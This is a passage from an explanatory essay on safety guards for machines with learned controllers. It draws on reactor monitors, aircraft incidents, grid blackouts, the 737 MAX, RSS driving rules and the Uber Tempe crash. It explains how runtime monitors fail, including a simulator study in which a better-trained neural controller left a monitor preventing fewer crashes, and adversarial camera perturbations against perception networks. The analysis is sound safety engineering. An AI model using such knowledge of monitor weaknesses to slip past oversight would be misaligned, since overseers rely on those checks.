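where pA and pB are now the assessors' estimates. British nuclear guidance recommends that nobody claim a probability of common-cause failure below 10⁻⁵. With that value for C, the example gives a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from the possibility that both channels are wrong in the same way.

Better channels can't reduce that half, so if engineers improved pA and pB to 10⁻⁴ each, the product would fall to 10⁻⁸ but the total would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby accept that this may be too pessimistic for systems such as trains, which need much lower rates. They describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo, in which assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is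 below 10⁻⁸. This requires no assumption about how the two beliefs are linked, but it leaves up to a 15% chance that the claim is wrong.

### False activations and aircraft monitors

At Sizewell either channel can trip the reactor, so adding B also adds false trips. Littlewood and Rushby apply the same idea to these:

B's false-trip rate ≤ false-trip rate if B is imperfect × probability that B is imperfect

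Here "imperfect" means able to trip falsely, and the probability that B is imperfect in this sense may differ from the probability that it can miss dangers. If there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, and an imperfect B would trip falsely once a year, the average is one false trip a century. Missed dangers matter only when the guard is needed, perhaps once a year or less, but a false trip can happen at any time. A guard whose false trips are dangerous may therefore need stronger evidence that it won't trip falsely than that it won't miss dangers.

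They then extend the analysis to aircraft, where a complex system runs continuously and a simple monitor raises an alarm if it detects unsafe behaviour. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

M + FA × pB

where FA is the complex system's rate of dangerous failures, pB is again the probability that the monitor isn't perfect, and M covers failures of parts that both use, such as sensors. Aviation guidelines already give credit for this arrangement. A complex system developed to the third-highest of their assurance levels can count as the highest if its monitor meets the highest.

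An incident in February 2005 shows how a monitor can fail to help. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of the pumps gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but its warning never reached the crew because another computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers were probably trying to avoid false alarms. The two researchers would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

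In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while. The monitor had worked as specified. A low pB therefore supports a safety claim only if the condition the guard checks is a good indicator of danger.

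### When the controller is learned

The aircraft formula fits a learned controller better than the reactor formula, because the controller runs all the time and creates the dangers that the guard has to handle. The derivation doesn't depend on how A works inside, so A could be a neural network. This inference from the mathematics holds only under some conditions.

Zhao and colleagues stress that a reactor's demands are separated by long periods of safe operation, and that a single control cycle isn't a demand. A robot policy that outputs 50 targets a second may turn one bad grasp into hundreds of bad commands, so engineers would have to count the whole episode as one demand. Even then, two episodes in the same untidy kitchen might not be independent.

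The more important condition is that the guard might actually be perfect. A perfect guard handles every dangerous situation, but the success rate of an imperfect one depends on which situations the controller creates.

#### A better controller and a less safe car

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, measured this dependence in a driving simulator. A neural network that learned by trial and error drove the car. A conventional program tracked obstacles ahead with a separate laser scanner and braked if the car was about to hit one. The researchers saved the network at five points during training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations.

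Each version of the network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The same run was then replayed with the monitor on, but the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash, so the crashes it prevented could be counted exactly. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
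|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

After the extra training, the network alone crashed less often in all four conditions, but the network and monitor together crashed more often in all four. With twice as many vehicles, the network alone had 26% fewer crashes, while the network and monitor together had 18% more. An engineer who measured the monitor's success rate with the second version of the network and assumed it would stay the same would have underestimated the fifth version's average crash rate by 39%.

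These figures don't predict how a real car would perform. Even the best version crashed about every three kilometres without the monitor, and the study followed only one network through training. In the study, the monitor also couldn't cause a crash, for instance by braking in front of another car. The monitor still made every version safer, and with it the fifth version was safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues say the study proves that the effect can occur but doesn't show whether it is common.

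#### Which dangers remain

Their explanation is that the network learned to avoid dangers the monitor could have handled, so a larger share of the remaining dangers were hard for the monitor. To see when this makes the car less safe, suppose the monitor prevents 90% of crashes into slow vehicles and 20% of crashes into pedestrians who step out from behind parked vans.

| | Dangers from slow vehicles | Dangers from hidden pedestrians | Share prevented | Crashes |
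|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 76% | 24 |
| After training, case 1 | 20 | 20 | 55% | 18 |
| After training, case 2 | 15 | 30 | 43% | 25.5 |

In the first case, the monitor's success rate falls but the car still becomes safer. In the second, the car becomes less safe because the network creates more dangers involving pedestrians, perhaps by driving faster past parked vans. If the monitor's success rate for each kind of danger stays the same, total crashes can rise only if at least one kind of danger becomes more frequent. It would therefore make sense for developers to count dangers by kind after each round of training, because one kind can become more frequent even if the total doesn't rise. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the simulator study doesn't break down its crashes by kind of danger.

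Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much more work than testing them separately. They also ask whether the problem would get worse if the controller were trained on the monitor's alerts, since it may learn to rely on the monitor.

#### What retraining leaves intact

With a possibly perfect guard, retraining the controller changes FA but not pB. Developers have to estimate FA again, and if it has risen tenfold, so has the product FA × pB. They don't have to verify the guard again, the advantage Hobbs and colleagues described, if the new controller stays within the conditions that the original verification covered. If it heats the reactor faster than before, a valve may now close too late.

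The monitor in the driving simulator missed at least a quarter of the crashes, so its probability of being imperfect, pB, is 1. The formula then gives an upper bound no better than the controller's own failure rate. The monitor was still useful, but engineers can claim only the benefit they have measured with that particular controller.

Sharing sensors with the controller limits how much safety even a very good guard can add. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a learned monitor that receives the same inputs as the component it checks, so a dirty lens could mislead both. Suppose a controller causes a dangerous failure once in 1,000 hours, and one in 50 of those failures comes from a sensor fault that also makes the guard miss the danger. M is then 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If pB is 10⁻³, all other failures add only about 10⁻⁶ per hour. Reducing pB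 tenfold through more thorough verification would lower the total by about 4%, while giving the guard a separate sensor could remove most of the rest.

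## When the limits themselves are wrong

A guard with no fault in its code or hardware can still enforce the wrong limit, and then every copy of it enforces the same wrong limit. Laboratory tests can't easily show whether people can write limits that hold in conditions they didn't foresee, so the best evidence comes from accident investigations. Almost none of that evidence concerns AI. The main cases come from power grids and one type of airliner, all with conventional controls. They are still relevant to learned controllers because engineers choose the thresholds for those controllers' guards in much the same way.

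### Overloads that looked like short circuits

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in Ohio, where power lines touched untrimmed trees while a utility's alarm system was not working. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concludes that protective relays then spread the failure much further and faster.

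Many high-voltage lines have impedance relays, which divide voltage by current. A short circuit raises the current and lowers the voltage, so a low ratio suggests a fault, and a very low one suggests a fault nearby. Each relay has three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and slightly more, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 extends far beyond the line and trips after one or two seconds, as a backup in case equipment further along fails to clear a fault.

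To detect distant faults, zone 3 has to trip at a higher ratio, closer to the ratio under heavy load. Suppose a relay with a zone 3 threshold of 80 ohms measures 200,000 volts and 1,000 amperes, a ratio of 200 ohms. If the voltage sags to 180,000 volts and the current rises to 2,250 amperes, the ratio falls to 80 ohms without any short circuit. Real relays also compare the timing of the current and voltage waves, but an overload can resemble a fault in that way too.

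The Sammis-Star line in Ohio tripped in this way at 16:05:57, when it had no fault but was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays that engineers had set to behave like them. Some of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached more than 200% beyond their own line and had no deliberate delay. The Task Force reported that all of these relays operated according to their settings.

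Without those trips, the overloaded lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something below them. One Ohio line lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating. The Task Force thinks even 15 minutes might have been enough for operators to recognise the problem and disconnect some customers in Ohio to save the rest, though it couldn't predict how long each line would have held.

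Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above because the relays could trip on heavy load. In February 2004 NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, told the owners of such lines to review their zone 3 settings. The Task Force asked NERC to extend the review to important lines at 115 and 138 kilovolts and to zone 2 relays with similar settings.

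### A frequency that the grid never reached

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a short circuit on a 500-kilovolt line. Protective equipment cleared the fault correctly in 42 milliseconds without disconnecting any solar plant, but the grid still lost nearly 1,200 megawatts of solar power. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of the loss to inverters that calculated a frequency below 57 hertz, when the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz.

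A real frequency of 57 hertz on a 60-hertz grid would mean the grid was close to collapse, so it is reasonable to let generators disconnect to protect themselves. NERC's standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at that level. The entry was meant to allow generators to trip, but manufacturers thought it required them to, and the inverters were set to trip within 10 milliseconds.

That left too little time to measure frequency reliably. An inverter estimates frequency from how fast the voltage wave advances, and a short circuit can shift the wave suddenly. The resulting error is roughly

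error in hertz = shift in degrees ÷ (360 × measuring time in seconds)

A backward phase shift of 10.8 degrees lowers the measured frequency by 3 hertz, from 60 to 57, when the measurement covers 10 milliseconds, but by only 0.006 hertz when it is averaged over five seconds.

The grid lost about another 450 megawatts because inverters stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal. They took about two minutes to return to full output. Many manufacturers had based their default settings on the 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, which was meant for generators under 10 megawatts on local networks and still favoured quick disconnection. Solar developers also had to buy inverters certified to that standard, even for large plants on the transmission grid, where NERC's rules conflicted with it.

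The manufacturer whose inverters had misread the frequency agreed with California's grid operator to add a delay of five seconds before low-frequency trips and two seconds before high-frequency trips. NERC also recommended that its standard state clearly that generators may trip outside the specified range but don't have to.

### Three voltage dips in a minute

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so breakers commonly reconnect a line automatically in case the fault has gone. This fault remained, and the breakers at the two ends of the line tried several times to reconnect it, producing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Protection systems cleared each one within 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disconnected from the grid.

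NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* found that the data centres' own protection had disconnected them. Computers and their cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage, so data centres switch to batteries during a voltage dip and normally switch back within moments. Some also count dips, an approach that Bauer (2025) calls "3 strikes you're out" in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*. They do this because repeated dips suggest that the grid is unreliable, and the batteries can't carry the load for long. After three dips within a minute, they typically move to backup generators and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand.

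The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected at once and stayed off for hours. Voltage had been low for only 166 milliseconds in total. By NERC's timings, a threshold of four dips would also have disconnected the data centres, but a threshold of five would not, because no minute contained five dips. Power Magazine argues that the problem was a lack of coordination between two protection schemes, not overly sensitive equipment.

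The grid coped easily that evening. Frequency rose to only 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting equipment that raises it. NERC then advised grid companies to account for data centres when setting automatic reconnection, and to study how much demand one fault could remove.

A larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. According to preliminary findings from PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and neighbouring states, 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected after a single, correctly cleared fault. The loss of demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts.

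### Spain's narrow margin

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage was too high. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it the first blackout of its kind on the European grid. The important limits were the highest voltage operators accepted and the voltage at which generators disconnected to protect their equipment.

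Spain's 400-kilovolt network had an upper operating limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Power Magazine reports that generators in Spain had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A wide operating range gives operators more freedom, and an overvoltage trip protects insulation and electronics. But together these limits let the grid run at a voltage where a small rise could disconnect power stations.

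Each disconnection then made the problem worse. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering net energy. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units at full output would absorb only 10 at half output, however high the voltage was, and none after it disconnected.

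At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation tripped in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts tripped in Badajoz, followed within about a second by 928 megawatts across five provinces. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had opened. Automatic load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of generation, worked but couldn't stop the collapse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

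Some generators probably tripped earlier than they should have. ENTSO-E's experts found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the grid's needs. Enlit, an energy industry publication, reports that some devices measured voltage away from the plant's connection point and that some tripped without delay.

Even the official European definition of a voltage violation excluded the overvoltage that led to the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, explains that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds. European rules for classifying incidents count a violation only after 30 seconds, so only the blackout was recorded.

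ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists oscillations, gaps in voltage control and rapid reductions in output as causes alongside the limits. Operators had to connect voltage-reducing equipment by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was in use a minute before the collapse. There had also been warnings, since overvoltage protection had frequently disconnected generators and customers in Spain before, according to EPRI, an electricity research institute.

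The experts recommended changes to voltage ranges, protection settings and automatic defence plans. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already called for a review of overvoltage settings on the networks that connect generators to the grid. But a better limit helps only if operators keep to it. Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia also had a blackout. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the country's grid had been running above its 420-kilovolt limit when overvoltage tripped all the transformers between its 400- and 110-kilovolt networks.

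### Why sensible thresholds fail together

In all these events, each device protected something its owner had good reason to protect. A single solar plant or data centre that disconnects by mistake causes the grid little trouble. The trouble came when many devices with the same or similar settings met the same condition at the same moment. The Task Force similarly said of 2003 that nobody had coordinated, or intended to coordinate, the settings of lines, generators and load shedding to prevent a cascade.

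Simultaneous trips become a cascade when each trip pushes other devices towards their thresholds. Suppose that every 1,000 megawatts of lost generation raises the voltage by 1%, and that 500 megawatts of the remaining generators have trip settings within each further 1%. A first loss of 1,000 megawatts then causes a second loss of 500, a third of 250 and so on. The total is

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2,000 megawatts

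If each 1% range of settings covers 1,500 megawatts of generators, the second loss is 1,500 megawatts, the third is 2,250, and the losses keep growing until few generators are left. The number of devices with nearly the same threshold can therefore matter as much as the threshold itself.

The false frequency reading in 2016 affected many inverters at once, but their disconnection didn't cause further false readings, so the event ended there. In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and in Virginia in 2026, the disconnection of the first group of data centres caused the second group to disconnect.

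One remedy is to stagger thresholds or delays across devices, as grid engineers do when they shed load in steps, but some devices then get less protection than their owners would choose. Cars and robots have a similar problem because guards with the same software usually have identical thresholds. A condition that causes a false trip in one machine could stop a whole fleet.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

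The 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing initially limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of movement, but raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that the function needed more effect at low speed.

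MCAS had a limit on how far each activation could move the stabiliser, but only the stabiliser's mechanical stop limited the total movement. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with their trim switches, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. If they reversed only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 3 degrees further nose-down after six activations. A cap on how fast torque may change has the same flaw if nothing limits the torque itself.

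MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and that Boeing's hazard analysis hadn't considered repeated activations. All 189 people on board died, and 157 more died in March 2019 when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after similar activations.

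Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide. In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved new software that compares both sensors and allows only one activation each time the aircraft pitches up too far. It also replaces the limit on a single movement with a limit on where MCAS can leave the stabiliser, so that the pilots can always control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.

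### Five ways to get a limit wrong

The cases suggest five kinds of mistake, each of which calls for a different check.

| Mistake | Example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Too tight | Zone 3 relays that tripped on heavy load | Compare the threshold with the worst condition that the machine should survive |
| Too loose | Spain's 435-kilovolt operating limit | Compare it with the level at which other devices start to trip |
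| Wrong quantity | MCAS movement per activation | Add up everything the limit allows over repeated use |
| Wrong measurement | Inverters that calculated 57 hertz | Play recordings of real disturbances into the device |
| Out of date | Large solar plants with settings for small generators | Review the limit when the machines or their surroundings change |

A single limit can have several of these flaws. The data centres' threshold was too tight for the line's normal reconnection sequence, and it also counted dips instead of measuring how long the voltage was low. A limit can also become too tight or too loose from one hour to the next, like the braking guard that was safe on a dry road but not on a wet one.

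Checking a guard against its specification wouldn't find any of these mistakes. For example, a correct mathematical proof could have confirmed that an inverter trips within 10 milliseconds of calculating 57 hertz. The checks in the table need information from outside the guard, such as how other companies' equipment behaves. Operators can learn from false trips that a limit is too tight, but a limit that is too loose may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

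### The cost of false trips

False trips pressure people to loosen a guard or switch it off, even when it is worth keeping. Suppose a factory's guard causes ten false trips a year, each costing $20,000, and prevents an average of one $10 million accident every 20 years. The false trips cost $200,000 a year, while the guard prevents an average of $500,000 a year in accident losses. But a manager who stays for three years will see about 30 false trips, and there is an 86% chance that no accident would have happened in that time even without the guard. To that manager, the guard will probably look like a waste of money. The test pilot who expected colleagues to switch off the F-16's ground-collision system after one false pull-up was describing the same pressure.

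Owners of wind turbines and owners of data centres with backup generators have good reason to keep a tight threshold, because the grid operator deals with most of the consequences of a false trip. People who bear the consequences of their own guard's false trips have more reason to loosen its threshold.

Loosening a limit is sometimes right, but it usually gives up some protection. Regions that removed their zone 3 relays eliminated the false trips those relays caused, but lost one form of backup against distant faults. Improving the measurement can be a better tradeoff. The five-second delay added after the Blue Cut fire kept the 57-hertz threshold and made inverters much less sensitive to brief disturbances, although an inverter now stays exposed to a truly low frequency for five seconds before it trips.

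A limit that can be changed remotely is easier to correct, but an intruder who can reprogram the guard over the network can change it too.

### How well can people correct a wrong limit?

Defenders of deterministic limits can reply that a wrong threshold is much easier to deal with than a fault in a neural network. Engineers can find the wrong value, publish it and correct it in every machine, without the side effects that retraining a network can have.

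During the Blue Cut fire investigation, manufacturers played recordings of the fault into their inverters and found that one model calculated a frequency close to 57 hertz. The grid companies searched their records and found eleven losses of solar power after faults between August 2016 and May 2017. NERC published the cause and a proposed correction within ten months of the fire. ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW* notes that an industry-wide alert followed.

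Correcting every machine was harder. One manufacturer said about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage, and some other manufacturers had gone out of business. NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another large loss of solar power in southern California in October 2017. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more disturbances between March and June 2024. The first removed 1,046 megawatts of wind and solar power. Protection had cleared the original fault correctly each time.

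Rules have also changed slowly. FERC, the US energy regulator, ordered new reliability standards for inverter-based generators in 2023, seven years after the Blue Cut fire, and was still considering the second group of them in February 2026 (FERC, 2026). Investigators have also had trouble getting data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the expert panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, and that some was still missing when it published its first report.

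People can usually identify and correct a wrong threshold, as the defenders say, but there is less evidence that they will do so before it causes harm. Engineers knew before the 2003 blackout that zone 3 relays could trip on heavy load, and Spain had frequent overvoltage trips before its blackout. The makers of new AI-controlled machines will have even less experience to draw on, so it would be prudent to treat their first limits as provisional and investigate every trip, including harmless ones.

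Data centres will show whether regulators can act faster this time. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already has ride-through requirements for them and demands detailed computer models to check compliance. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026), issued six days before the 3,800-megawatt loss in Virginia, gives NERC until 31 December 2026 to submit the first national standards. According to PJM, those standards won't specify how low a voltage data centres must ride through, and NERC is expected to add that requirement in 2027.

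## What the guard can detect, and whether stopping is safe

A correct limit does nothing if the guard doesn't detect that the machine has crossed it. This is rarely a problem for a torque cap, since a current sensor supplies nearly everything the guard needs. A collision guard must detect the position and speed of people and vehicles, and sometimes classify them. Laser scanners can provide enough of this information in a factory. On a street, designers usually use neural networks, so the guard depends on the kind of component it was meant to protect against.

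### A formula for a safe distance

The best-known rules for a driverless car's collision guard are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases them on the legal duty of care. A car surrounded by motorway traffic can't protect itself against everything other drivers might do, so RSS defines which of their mistakes a careful driver has to allow for.

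When one car follows another, the worst case it considers is that the front car brakes hard without warning, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds. The smallest safe distance is then

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2b) − v_f² ÷ (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

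Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared:

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| v_r × ρ | Travel during the response time at the original speed | 12.5 m |
| ½ × a × ρ² | Extra travel from accelerating during that time | 0.25 m |
| (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2b) | Rear car's braking distance | 56.3 m |
| v_f² ÷ (2B) | Front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts | 39.1 m |
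| Total | Smallest safe distance | 30.0 m |

Under RSS, a gap below 30 metres is dangerous, and the rear car must brake after its response time until the gap is safe again. The car calculates a separate limit for each road user and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof that the rule for following another car prevents collisions, provided the cars move as the model assumes.

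The safe distance depends heavily on B. If the front car might brake at 10 metres per second squared, it rises to 38 metres. With no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat it as already stationary and keep 69 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such values, because cautious values make the proof cover more real situations but slow traffic.

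The same method covers pedestrians. If a person has a response time of half a second and accelerates and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, they could move 50 centimetres from a standstill before stopping again. A car must therefore be able to stop before it comes within 50 centimetres of them.

RSS also needs assumptions about objects hidden from the car's sensors. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, but motorway drivers often follow more closely than that. RSS allows this on the assumption that the car in front is keeping a safe distance from whatever it hides. If the front car swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the car behind may hit that vehicle without having broken a rule.

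### Errors that the formula can't correct

A mistake in measuring distance can lead to a collision even when the cars follow the rule and nothing is hidden. Suppose the real gap in the first example is 25 metres, but the perception software reports 30. The guard calculates that the gap is just large enough. If the front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car responds exactly as the rule requires, the rear car hits the front car at 7.8 metres per second, or 28 kilometres per hour.

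An error in speed has a similar effect. If the software reports the front car's speed as 27 metres per second when it is 25, the calculated safe distance falls from 30 metres to 23.5.

A small error matters if it puts an object in the wrong lane. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and there's no room to change lanes, the car has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more. If the vehicle is parked beside the road, the car can continue. An error of 5 metres, less than 3.5% of the distance, can cause the car to respond to the wrong case.

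Missing an object entirely is worse, because the guard calculates limits only for the road users on its list. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recorded driving scene in which a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the car's own lane for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds. Avoiding it by braking alone would have required a deceleration of at least 10 metres per second squared, the highest value the calculation allowed, although a gentle lane change would have worked. In the same scene, the detector reported a nonexistent object for 24 frames. Braking for it would have averaged about 1.5 metres per second squared and cut the car's speed by 17.5 metres per second.

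Engineers can use RSS to decide which of these errors deserve attention. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) marks a missed object as safety-critical if it is closer than its RSS distance. This works in testing, where people have labelled the objects' true positions, but a car on the road has no such labels.

#### Three sensing systems and a vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did consider perception errors. They aim for no more than one safety-critical sensing error in a billion hours, and propose three separately developed systems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them do. If each system misses a danger with probability p, and reports a false one with probability p, the probability of either error after the vote is at most

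6 × c × p²

The factor c measures how much the systems tend to fail together, and equals 1 if their errors are independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the result is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Each system would then need about 10⁵ hours of testing instead of 10⁹.

However, at that p, the target allows a c of no more than about 1.7. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs failed together about ten times as often as independence predicts. If c were 10, each system would need an error rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors fail for different reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can mislead radar. They expect fog to make a camera miss objects and a lidar report false ones. Their argument is plausible, but showing that c is below 2 would require observing many rare joint failures.

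### Guards that allow for perception error

Another approach is to assume a limit on how wrong the perception software can be and choose a command that is safe for every possibility within that limit. If a reported gap of 30 metres could be anything from 25 to 35, the guard uses 25. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) generalises this with a method that finds the true states that could have produced the network's output and gives the riskiest one to the controller. The system provably stays safe if the network's errors remain within the assumed limit.

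*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) applies the idea to deliberate attacks. An attacker who alters a camera image very slightly may be able to change a network's output a great deal. The guard assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each input value. While the machine runs, verification software calculates the highest and lowest outputs the network could have produced from any image within that limit. The guard then looks for a command that keeps the machine safe at every position between them.

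The test used a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a network that estimates its position from runway images of 8 by 16 pixels. Without the guard, the attack steered the aircraft off the runway. With it, the aircraft stayed on, as did all 100,000 simulated paths consistent with the guard's observations. Each step took 0.032 seconds, within the 0.1-second control period. For a few metres, the guard's range of possible positions extended past the runway's edge. The guard ordered the sharpest permitted right turn, which was the safe direction from every position in that range.

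In a second test, a simulated vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. A standard guard, which treated the estimate as correct, let the vehicle leave its permitted area in some runs. GUARDIAN kept it inside in every run and became more cautious where the landmarks gave poorer information.

The guarantee requires a known bound on the attack and on the network's ordinary error. It also requires one direction of control that is safe for every position the machine might be in, as on the runway. There may be no such direction in a gap between two obstacles. The calculation done in advance grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine, so this version suits small problems.

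A bound on measurement error doesn't help much with missed objects. If the guard had to assume that an undetected person might be standing anywhere, the only command it could permit would be to stay still. Designers therefore have to claim that the network almost always detects people within a certain distance, and that claim is statistical.

### Tempe, 2018: waiting to avoid a false alarm

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

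The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and could have stopped in under 30 metres. But according to the full NTSB report, the system classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Whenever the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and might expect a cyclist in a traffic lane to ride along that lane. It never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path.

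Uber had also limited how the car could respond. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or changing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

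If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the delay used up nearly all of that time. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

Without the delay, the limits would still have prevented a stop. Deceleration rising at 5 metres per second cubed takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road. At that rate, it would have needed about 18 metres to stop from about 40 miles per hour, and it had a little over 20. By this rough calculation, immediate full braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed and might have prevented the collision.

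The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber had set it to deactivate whenever the automated system was driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber also left the Volvo's emergency braking on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied. But the original sensors had detected the woman in time, and a simpler guard that compared her successive positions without classifying her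 could have calculated that she was crossing.

### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that did the harm

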